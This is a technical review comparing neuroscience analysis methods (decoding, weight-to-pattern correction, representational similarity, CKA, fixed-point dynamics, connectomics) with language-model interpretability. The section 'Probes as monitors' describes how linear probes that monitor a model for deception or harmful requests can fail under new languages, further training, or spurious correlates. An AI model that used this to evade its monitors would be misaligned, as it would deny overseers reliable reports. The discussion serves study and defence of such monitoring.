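A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and records a signal from each one that depends on blood oxygen. Early studies asked where this signal rose or fell during a task. Multi-voxel pattern analysis asks what information the pattern across many voxels contains. Suppose a volunteer looks at pictures of faces and houses. For each picture, the researchers store the voxel values as a list $x$, and they choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

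$$p(\text{face}) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

is close to 1 for faces and close to 0 for houses. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on recordings that they did not use to fit it. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial, illustrates why the pattern can matter more than any one measurement. In its example, the responses to two classes overlap heavily in each of two channels, but a line across the plane formed by both channels separates them.

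A linear probe uses the same formula, with the activations of hidden units in place of voxels. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of reading parts of speech from a language model. The probe receives the model's activations at each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace probing to brain studies from 2003, 2005 and 2008. Four groups of machine learning researchers published probes of artificial networks in 2016. The brain studies came years earlier, but the dates alone don't show whether those groups borrowed the idea. Classifiers were already ordinary tools in machine learning, so someone with a table of activations could easily have thought of fitting one to it independently.

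A 2016 study found that linear probes separate object classes more easily in the deeper layers of an image network. Later studies read the grammatical structure of sentences from language models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that linear probes read high-level properties of meaning most easily from a transformer's middle layers. Neuroscientists have also trained a decoder on brain activity from one moment in a trial and tested it on activity from other moments, which shows how long the brain keeps information in the same form.

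### Readable and used information

Suppose a network has two hidden units that copy its two inputs, $a_1 = x_1$ and $a_2 = x_2$, and its output is $y = a_1$. A probe can read $x_2$ perfectly from the hidden units, but the second unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so removing it does not change the output. A probe's accuracy therefore shows that information can be read from the activations, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

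Neuroscientists call an extreme version of this problem "decoding from the retina". The signals from the eye must contain, in some form, the information a person uses to recognise objects by sight. A powerful enough classifier could therefore identify objects from those signals, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Likewise, in a network whose layers each depend only on the one before, processing can't add information about the input, so whatever a probe can read from a late layer, some probe could also read from an early one. He and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

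Probe accuracies show where in a model a property is easiest to read, but they don't show that the model uses the property there or computes one property before another. Researchers can easily infer too much from them, as in an influential argument about the language model BERT. Probes read surface features of a text best in BERT's early layers, grammar in later layers, and meaning in layers later still. As Davies and Khakzar recount, researchers argued from this that BERT processes language in the same order as traditional language software.

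A powerful probe can also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang demonstrated this in 2019 with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn labels that the researchers assigned at random. The model can't have learned anything about such labels, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on parts of speech, its score on parts of speech is poor evidence about the model. In 2020 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested more directly whether probes can read information that a model doesn't need. They inserted a property at random into half of the inputs in an artificial data set. Probes could still read the property, although its random placement made it useless for the task.

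Many researchers therefore use only linear probes. They usually argue that a linear probe extracts roughly what the next stage of processing could easily extract, since a neuron or hidden unit begins by taking a weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues consider this reasonable but not always right, because many computations in the dendrites of real neurons, and most steps between layers of a network, are nonlinear. A linear probe can also miss information that the network uses. They mention a more graded alternative, which is to measure how complex a rule the probe needs instead of testing whether it succeeds.

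Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong noted the danger of unrestricted decoders in 2005. The first probes of neural networks followed in 2016, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in 2019. Had AI researchers applied the 2005 warning to the first probes, they could have tested them on random labels from the start. But neuroscientists were still debating the problem in the late 2010s and had no agreed solution for AI researchers to adopt.

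AI researchers can also test whether a network uses the information that a probe reads, because they can change its activations more precisely than neuroscientists can usually change brain activity. One experiment used sentences that begin ambiguously, such as "I saw the boy and the girl". If the speaker saw both children, the sentence is already complete. If "the girl" starts a new clause, the next words might be "was tall". The researchers trained probes to read the grammatical structure from a language model's activations, then altered the activations until the probe gave the other reading. The model's predictions changed, which is evidence that it uses that information. Other researchers delete the information that a probe reads and check whether the model performs worse.

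Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about where the model processes the information. Ivanova and colleagues point out that deleting part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a model even if it first uses that information several layers later.

### What a decoder's weights mean

After training a successful decoder, researchers naturally want to know which voxels or hidden units carry the signal, and the weights look like the answer. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that they are not. Suppose channel 1 records a signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance:

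$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although channel 2 contains no signal. The weights correctly describe the decoder, whose output depends on both channels, and are misleading only when read as a map of where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who could remove the wrong tissue by using such a map to decide where to cut.

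A channel without signal can get a larger weight than one with signal. In another of their examples, the two classes have the same average in channel 2 and differ only in channel 1. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. This works because the noise in the two channels is correlated, so channel 2 helps to cancel the noise in channel 1.

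The remedy is a formula that turns the weights $W$ into a pattern $A$, which shows how strongly each channel expresses the decoded signal:

$$A = \Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels, and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is that of the decoder's outputs. With a single output, the formula measures how much each channel changes, on average, when the decoded signal rises by one. If the signal has variance 1, the disturbance has variance 4 and the two are uncorrelated, the heartbeat example gives

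$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the decoder's output has variance 1, so no further division is necessary. The pattern correctly places the whole signal in channel 1. Weights and pattern agree only when the channels are uncorrelated with one another, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

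Haufe and colleagues won the journal NeuroImage's award for the best single paper of 2014, and brain researchers still use the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, from 2026, applied it with a ready-made function in MNE-Python, a software toolbox for brain recordings. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, also from 2026, applied it to connections between brain regions and explained why it is needed with a two-channel example similar to the one above.

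The correction applies only to linear decoders, and it can't fix a decoder that has picked out the wrong signal. It also doesn't show whether decodable information is used, since a channel can express a signal that nothing downstream uses.

### Steering and erasing

The difference between weights and patterns matters for steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. They can take the direction from a probe's weights, or they can average the activations over examples of each class, such as true and false statements, and subtract one average from the other. In language models, the difference of averages can steer better than the probe's weights.

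Haufe's algebra suggests a reason. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class. The standard linear discriminant classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The overall covariance is $\Sigma + c\,\delta\delta^{T}$, where $c$ is a positive number that depends on the sizes of the classes, so the corrected pattern is proportional to

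$$\big(\Sigma + c\,\delta\delta^{T}\big)\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \big(1 + c\,\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\big)\,\delta$$

The expression in brackets on the right is just a number. For this classifier, then, the pattern is the difference of the class averages.

In the heartbeat example, adding the pattern (1, 0) to the channels raises $s = x_1 - x_2$ by 1 and leaves $d = x_2$ unchanged. Adding the weights (1, −1) raises $s$ by 2 but also lowers $d$ by 1. In a language model, $d$ might be the topic or tone of a text, so steering with the weights would change things the researcher meant to leave alone. The difference of averages, meanwhile, includes everything else that differs between the two sets of examples, so if the true statements happen to be shorter, the direction will partly represent length. The use of this difference in language models is not evidence that the method came from neuroimaging,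 because subtracting two averages is one of the first things anyone would try.

Researchers who delete information face the same choice. One simple procedure removes the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's weights. In the heartbeat example, this turns both channels into $d + s/2$. The probe now reads zero, but half of the signal remains in channel 1 and the other half has moved into channel 2. Another classifier could still detect it, though less accurately. Removing the new direction as well would delete the disturbance along with the signal. Subtracting the pattern multiplied by the probe's reading instead leaves $d$ in both channels, as the researcher intended. If a model gets worse after a deletion, the cause could therefore be a poorly chosen direction rather than the loss of the information under study.

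### Probes as monitors

A brain–computer interface, which lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals, only has to decode the patient's intention accurately, so its designers don't need to know what the weights mean. Haufe and colleagues contrast this with surgery, where the surgeon has to know where in the brain a function resides.

A probe that monitors an AI model for signs of trouble is closer to a brain-computer interface. It can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, as long as the probe keeps predicting the behaviour. Google DeepMind's linear probes for harmful requests, which outperformed sparse autoencoder features, are an example. Deception is another obvious target, and He and colleagues use deceptive versus truthful behaviour as their example of something a decoder might predict.

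That condition can fail even when a decoder has a high test score. Suppose that channel 2 stops recording the heartbeat and picks up an unrelated disturbance of the same size. The decoder $x_1 - x_2$ now contains two disturbances with a combined variance of 8, compared with 4 for channel 1 alone, so subtracting channel 2 makes the decoder less accurate. A probe could fail in a similar way when users write in a new language, or when a company trains the model further after fitting the probe. The probe may also have learned a correlate of deception, such as a role-playing style, and so miss deception in plain prose. Testing a monitor on kinds of input that were absent from its training data addresses both problems, but only for the kinds that someone thinks to include.

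Neuroscientists also use encoding models, which work in the opposite direction from decoders and predict brain activity from a list of features. This shows how much of the activity those features explain. If phonetic features predict a region's activity much better than grammatical ones, the region probably processes phonetics more than grammar, even if a decoder can recover both. He and colleagues found encoding models comparatively rare in AI interpretability, although they could show how much of a layer's activity known features leave unexplained. By the definitions used here, they are close to unused. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations from features, but they learn those features instead of testing ones a researcher has chosen.

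### Representational similarity analysis

A probe needs a labelled variable. Comparing a whole brain region with a whole network layer is hard for a different reason, because nobody knows which unit corresponds to which voxel, and the numbers of units and voxels usually differ. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew on older work in psychology and mathematics to avoid this problem. They measured how far apart the responses to different stimuli were within each system, then compared those distances across systems, which does not require matching units to voxels.

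*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for comparing two systems, such as a brain region and a neural network. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli and, for each system, makes a table of the distances between every pair of activity patterns. A common choice of distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. The researcher then compares the tables. Suppose the distances in a brain region are 0.2 between cat and dog, 0.8 between dog and hammer, and 0.9 between cat and hammer, and a network's are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The values differ, but both systems put the three pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing ranks because a scanner may distort the distances in unknown ways while preserving their order.

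The last step is to test whether the agreement could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the stimulus labels in one table many times and counts how often the shuffled table agrees with the other table as well as the original did. Three stimuli would be too few for this test, but Nili and colleagues used 92 images, which give 4,186 distances. In the human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the images had formed two main clusters, animate and inanimate, with a smaller cluster of human and animal faces within the animate one.

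### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wanted to know whether networks that start from different random weights learn similar representations. Their measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, starts with two tables, $X$ and $Y$. Each has a row for every input and a column for every hidden unit, and the average of each column is zero. The product $XX^{T}$ then contains the similarity of every pair of inputs, measured as a dot product, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of similarities:

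$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{T},\,YY^{T}\rangle}{\|XX^{T}\|_F\,\|YY^{T}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{T}Y\|_F}$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets of similarities are proportional. As *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains, CKA is closely related to representational similarity analysis, but CKA uses the sizes of the similarities, while the 2008 method uses their ranks.

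Rotating all the activations together or multiplying them by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them in one direction does not. Kornblith and colleagues justified this choice by proving that a score which ignores every reversible linear change can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks where earlier measures failed. They also used it to show that early layers, but not later ones, learn similar representations from different sets of images.

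Their paper credits neuroscience, citing Kriegeskorte's 2008 paper, a 1998 paper by Shimon Edelman, and a 2000 comparison of neural networks by Laakso and Cottrell. It also notes that the linear version of CKA is equivalent to two older statistics, the RV coefficient of 1976 and Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. CKA therefore counts as borrowed, though by machine learning in general rather than by AI safety research. The result still matters to AI safety researchers because many of them assume that different models contain the same features and circuits. If that is wrong, they will have to interpret each new model from scratch.

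### How similarity scores mislead

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and have a CKA near zero, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows. A small example is enough. Take a network with two rectified units whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't affect the output. If one copy of the network has this change in the first unit and another copy has it in the second, their CKA is

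$$\frac{100\times 1+1\times 100}{100^2+1^2}\approx 0.02$$

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that much gentler changes can also alter measured similarities. Their simplest model has four neurons whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle $\varphi$ does not change how well a linear decoder can recover the direction. But the similarity between responses to neighbouring test directions is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which is 0 when the preferred directions line up with the test directions and 0.5 when they are 45 degrees off. A researcher who saw only the similarity tables for these two cases might conclude that one network keeps the directions separate and the other blends them.

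High scores can also mislead. Suppose one network represents two uncorrelated variables, with variances 9 and 1, and a second network represents only the one with variance 9. Their CKA is $9/\sqrt{9^2+1^2}$, or 0.994, although the second network lacks the other variable completely. The score would be just as high if the missing variable were the one that distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones.

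Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed that this happens with real recordings. They adjusted random noise step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, and checked along the way how well a decoder could read the details of the monkeys' task from it. In one experiment, monkeys were instructed to attend to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. When the noise reached a CKA close to 1, a decoder still read this instruction less accurately from the noise than from the recordings. No single threshold worked for every dataset, since on another measure a score above 0.5 was good enough for one set of recordings but a different set required 0.8.

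Chance similarity also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why larger networks would seem to converge even if they did not. For unrelated representations, the expected CKA grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks score higher. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

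To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, and recomputed the score each time. If the original analysis used the best match among layers, they did the same for each shuffled version. They then set the score to zero unless it exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Most of the apparent convergence in CKA and similar measures disappeared. Agreement remained on which inputs each model places closest to a given input (its nearest neighbours), but not on how close they are. This agreement is harder to produce by chance. Among 1,001 inputs, unrelated models share on average 1% of an input's 10 nearest neighbours, however wide the models are.

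The 2008 paper on representational similarity analysis already used shuffling, in the form of randomization tests, and Nili and colleagues built these tests into their toolbox. Gröger and colleagues point out that statisticians had also described how to correct for picking the best of many results, in 1993 and again in 2002 for brain imaging, but that studies of representational similarity had not applied the correction. Machine learning researchers took the comparison of similarity tables from neuroscience and cited it, but often left out the test for chance. As a result, some of them reported a convergence between models that was largely an effect of size.

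## Dynamical analysis of recurrent networks

Probes and similarity scores work on snapshots of a network's activity. Some computations only become visible over time, such as adding up evidence from a flickering picture until one answer is clearly ahead. To study these, computational neuroscientists train recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves. If $x_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the input, then

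$$x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t)$$

with the same function $F$ at every step. Brain circuits are also full of feedback connections. The neuroscientist trains the network on a task that an animal performs, specifying the right answers but not how to reach them. The network's solution is then a hypothesis about the animal's.

Neuroscientists treat a recurrent network as a dynamical system because a network of 1,000 units can have a million recurrent weights, and reading them one by one explains little. The network's state is a point that moves by a fixed rule through a space with one dimension per unit. Neuroscientists study where the point comes to rest and what moves it from one resting place to another.

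### Fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a procedure. They hold the input constant, often at zero, and search for states that the network hardly changes. For a network that updates in steps, the quantity to minimise is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step:

$$q(x)=\tfrac12\,\|F(x)-x\|^2$$

Their own networks ran in continuous time, where $F$ gives the velocity directly, but they note that the method works equally well for networks that update in discrete steps. A state with $q=0$ is a fixed point, and a state where $q$ is small but not zero drifts slowly. Slow points can matter as much as fixed points, since a network that has to store something for thirty seconds doesn't need to store it permanently.

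The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts $x$ to reduce $q$. Where it ends can depend on where it starts, so researchers repeat it from hundreds of states that the network visited during the task. The search can also find saddles, which are fixed points that draw states in from most directions and push them away along a few. Running the network until it settled would miss these and find only attractors, the fixed points that draw in all nearby states.

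Close to a fixed point $x^*$, the rule is approximately linear:

$$x_{t+1}-x^*\approx J\,(x_t-x^*)$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ contains the derivative of each unit's next value with respect to each unit's present value. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction along which $J$ only scales a displacement, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A displacement along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at every step, and one with an eigenvalue of 1.2 grows by 20%. A negative eigenvalue makes the displacement reverse direction at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state spiral.

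Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points in a 1,000-unit network that had to remember three independent bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief pulses. From 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had no obvious use. To test whether the saddles mattered, they gradually raised the strength of one pulse from zero. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's state passed closer to a saddle and then switched to the other memory, so the saddle marks the threshold for changing that bit.

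### How an eigenvalue near 1 stores a running total

Let $h$ be the state's position along one eigenvector, with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Suppose that the network is reading a review, and that each positive word adds 1 to $h$, each negative word subtracts 1, and neutral words do nothing:

$$h_t=\lambda\,h_{t-1}+u_t$$

The review starts with two positive words and a negative one, so the correct total is 1. Twenty neutral words follow.

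| Eigenvalue | $h$ after three words | $h$ after 20 neutral words | Time constant, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| 1.05 | 1.15 | 3.06 | none (grows) |

The time constant, $1/|\ln\lambda|$, is the number of words after which a stored value has faded to about 37% of its original size. If the eigenvalue is exactly 1, every value of $h$ is a fixed point, and the fixed points form a line. Neuroscientists call this line a line attractor if nearby states return to it. The neurons that hold the eyes steady are a classic example, where each position on the line represents a direction of gaze.

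### Context-dependent choice in prefrontal cortex

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used the procedure in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013) to study how the brain ignores irrelevant information. Two macaques watched moving dots of two colours, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, which they did by looking at one of two targets. A common theory was that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

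Recordings of 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals contradicted this for motion. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore shifted the population's activity further along the direction that encodes motion than moderate motion it was supposed to use. Yet the ignored motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice.

The researchers then trained a recurrent network on a similar task and searched for its fixed points. These formed two approximate line attractors, one for each context, and the state moved along the line as relevant evidence accumulated. Surprisingly, irrelevant inputs also pushed the state along the line, and the network then undid the push. Two units are enough to show how. Let $a$ be the position along the line and $b$ a unit that fades:

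$$a_{t+1}=a_t+k\,b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=\tfrac12\,b_t$$

A pulse of motion sets $(a,b)$ to $(1,1)$ and a pulse of colour sets it to $(1,-1)$, so both move $a$ by the same amount. If $k=\tfrac12$, $a$ then goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2 after the motion pulse, but goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and approaches 0 after the colour pulse. If $k=-\tfrac12$, the colour signal persists and the motion signal decays. The lasting effect of a pulse is its overlap with the direction $(1,2k)$, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. In their network, the context signal changes this vector by moving the state to a region where the units respond differently. A probe that read $a$ immediately after the pulse would find no difference between the signal that will persist and the one that will decay.

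The network did not match the monkeys perfectly. One animal's colour signals were ambiguous and might be consistent with early filtering, and the brain's motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's did not. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) raised a more serious doubt in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. They fitted dynamical models directly to prefrontal recordings and found that models in which context changed the recurrent dynamics did as well as models in which it slightly changed the inputs. The trained network therefore showed that late selection can work, but not that the monkeys' brains use it.

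### Line attractors in sentiment networks

Sussillo later took the method to Google Brain, where he co-wrote *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019). He and his colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. In one trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a line. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average review had 175 words. The network mostly counted positive and negative words. Words such as "amazing" moved its state one way along the line, words such as "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

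A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on the Yelp reviews, and the recurrent network scored 95.1%, so counting could account for nearly all of the network's performance. Part of the remaining 1.7 points presumably comes from phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a network trained on an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The network still had a line attractor, along with faster-fading directions for the two modifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) gives the general rule that the attractor has $N-1$ dimensions for $N$ categories. Three categories therefore need a triangle, a shape that also appears in research on belief states in transformers.

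The linear approximation was good for one word at a time, with an error of about 10%. The errors accumulated over a whole review, and a linearised copy of the network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the original, so the copy's poor performance came from the approximation rather than from a general limit of linear models.

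### Standard transformers

AI safety researchers have made little use of these methods, and *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same is true of language model research generally. A sound reason for this is that each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves alone. The model also stops after its last layer, whether or not its state has settled.

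Eigenvalues also lose much of their meaning. Suppose one layer turns $(a,b)$ into $(0,2a)$ and the next turns $(a,b)$ into $(2b,0)$. Every eigenvalue of both layers is zero, and repeating either layer would reduce the state to zero in two steps. But applying the first layer and then the second turns $(a,b)$ into $(4a,0)$.

Some researchers have treated a transformer's layers as time steps. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) plotted each unit's activation in Llama 3.1 8B against its rate of change from layer to layer. They found that the curves made 10.7 turns on average, and about none when they shuffled the layers. But any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while that rate is negative. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that about 98% of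 the eigenvalues of the layers' average Jacobians form complex pairs, and interprets this as rotation. But about 99% would do so in a matrix of random numbers the size of Llama's, 4,096 by 4,096. Neither number is much evidence about what the model computes. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the lower layers behave somewhat like an attractor, which is more interesting and might be related to how models compensate for ablation.

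### Text generation

The objection is weaker when a model writes text, because the whole model is then applied repeatedly, adding a token to the text each time. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes this as $H_{t+1}=F(H_t)$, where $H$ contains the hidden states at every position in the context window. With 1,000 positions and 4,096 numbers at each, $H$ has about four million dimensions, and models usually choose tokens partly at random. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) simplifies the problem by keeping one state per sentence. It describes the sequence as steady drift plus noise, with occasional switches between regimes, and suggests that some switches could be slips into misaligned states, which would give the method a direct use in safety.

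Researchers can also study the dynamics of a model's text output without examining its internals. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two versions. On a scale where 1 means that each text is identical to the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random between prompts or alternated among four models. This is good evidence of an attractor, but it doesn't show what inside the models produces it.

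### Looped and state-space models

The objection does not hold for looped models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to an internal state before they produce an answer. This repetition lets them reason for longer without producing text, which gives safety researchers a reason to study the state.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for up to 128 loops on mathematics problems. In three of them, each layer in the loop quickly settled at its own fixed point, so the state repeated the same cycle on every loop. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, and earlier tests had shown that it performs worse when run for more loops than in training.

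To isolate the cause, the researchers trained small models in which a number, $\rho$, set how much of the state carried over from one loop to the next. Training used at most 16 loops. The model stayed stable far beyond that when $\rho$ was 0.25, but when $\rho$ was 1, the state kept growing and the predictions deteriorated. A factor of 1 was ideal in the sentiment networks, but the looped models differ because they receive the same question again at every loop. Without the rest of the network, a constant input of 1 adds up to 100 after 100 loops when $\rho$ is 1, and levels off at 1.33 when $\rho$ is 0.25. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the repetition is necessary, because without it a loop that readily settles reaches a fixed point that doesn't depend on the question. In safety testing, results at eight loops are a poor guide to behaviour at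 fifty unless the state has settled.

Some looped models built for puzzles such as Sudoku flip back and forth around the solution. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) introduced damping to prevent this. For example, an eigenvalue of −1.2 makes the flips grow, but moving only halfway to the new state at each step changes it to −0.1 without moving the fixed point. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) tested predictions based on the eigenvalues. When a model's state was already close to the solution, they reduced the oscillation to half or zero, kept the rest of the state and let the model continue. The Jacobian accurately predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how many steps the change would save. Unlike ablation, this intervention removed only the oscillation and left every part of the network working. However, suppressing the oscillation before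 the answer had stabilised made the model worse at its task. The analysis near the solution correctly described the oscillation as a delay there, but did not show that it had been useful earlier.

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent in a different way. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every token. According to the equations in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026), each new token multiplies the influence of earlier tokens by $e^{-a\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ depends on the new token. If $a\Delta$ is 0.01, the factor is about 0.99 and most of the influence remains, but if $a\Delta$ is 3, the factor is about 0.05 and a single token almost erases it. Researchers can therefore calculate how long a layer retains information without searching for fixed points, although the result depends on the text.

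Most of this work is general machine learning research, and much of it aims to make models faster or more stable. Blayney and colleagues rely on machine learning research from 2019 onwards and cite neither Sussillo and Barak nor Mante. This is hardly a reinvention, since linearising around a fixed point is textbook mathematics. The search for saddles and slow points is more distinctive, and AI safety researchers almost never use it, though some know of it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite Sussillo and Barak when they list trajectories through a state space among the forms a mechanism can take.

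### Limits of fixed-point analysis

Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. No search can guarantee that it has found every fixed point, and the analyst has to decide how slowly the state must change at a point for that point to count. *JEDI* (2026), a neuroscience paper that uses a later version of the software, used a cut-off of $10^{-15}$ for a simulated task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from motor cortex. A looped language model with 4,096 numbers for each of 200 tokens has a state of about 819,000 dimensions, some 800 times as many as the three-bit network. Running such a model will still reveal its attractors, but finding its saddles requires the full search.

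Fixed points describe a network whose input is constant. When a network reads a review, each word changes its state, so the analysis is useful only if those changes are small or the state quickly returns to near a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak left changing inputs for later work. Looped models suit the method better because the question stays constant while the loop runs, but each question has its own fixed points.

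Even a correct description of a network's dynamics may not be detailed enough to show how to change it. Nearly all the sentiment networks had a line attractor, but their internal designs differed, so knowing about the line doesn't tell an engineer which weights to change. Networks that perform equally well can also have different dynamics. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026), a physics paper that cites both Mante and Sussillo and Barak, describes ten tiny looped transformers that differed only in their starting weights. All ten learned to make a simple decision with perfect accuracy. In five of them, the fixed point for the wrong answer vanished once the evidence passed a threshold, and the decision took twice as long whenever the evidence was a quarter as far past that threshold. In another, the fixed point remained but became unstable,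 and the network's state circled it for a while before escaping. The relation between evidence and decision time did not hold there, so an analysis of one of the first five would have given the wrong prediction for this network, despite its identical design, training and test score.

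## Wiring diagrams of brains and circuits in language models

Connectomics starts with the individual connections in a network, which researchers who study its dynamics usually set aside. Neuroscientists cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from one image to the next. They mark each synapse, a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a connectome, which lists which neurons connect to each other and how many synapses each connection has. A model's weights are the equivalent of a connectome, and AI researchers can learn from connectomics how far wiring alone explains a network.

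### The roundworm's 302 neurons

In 1986 the roundworm *C. elegans* became the first animal with a fully mapped connectome, according to the Simons Foundation (2022). It has 302 neurons, and their connections are largely the same from worm to worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, however, describes a major gap in the map of the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that a few neurons were typical of the rest.

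Researchers could immediately use the map to choose which neurons to kill with a laser when they wanted to explain a behaviour. Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, report that this work had revealed functions for more than 60% of the worm's neuron types. But they also describe a "surprising failure" to predict from the map which connections would matter. One type of touch sensor in the tail has 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes is essential for the worm's escape from a touch, and it receives just four of the synapses. For touches to the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58.

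A synapse count doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits its target, or how strongly. Genes don't reliably predict this either. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY by releasing a different chemical.

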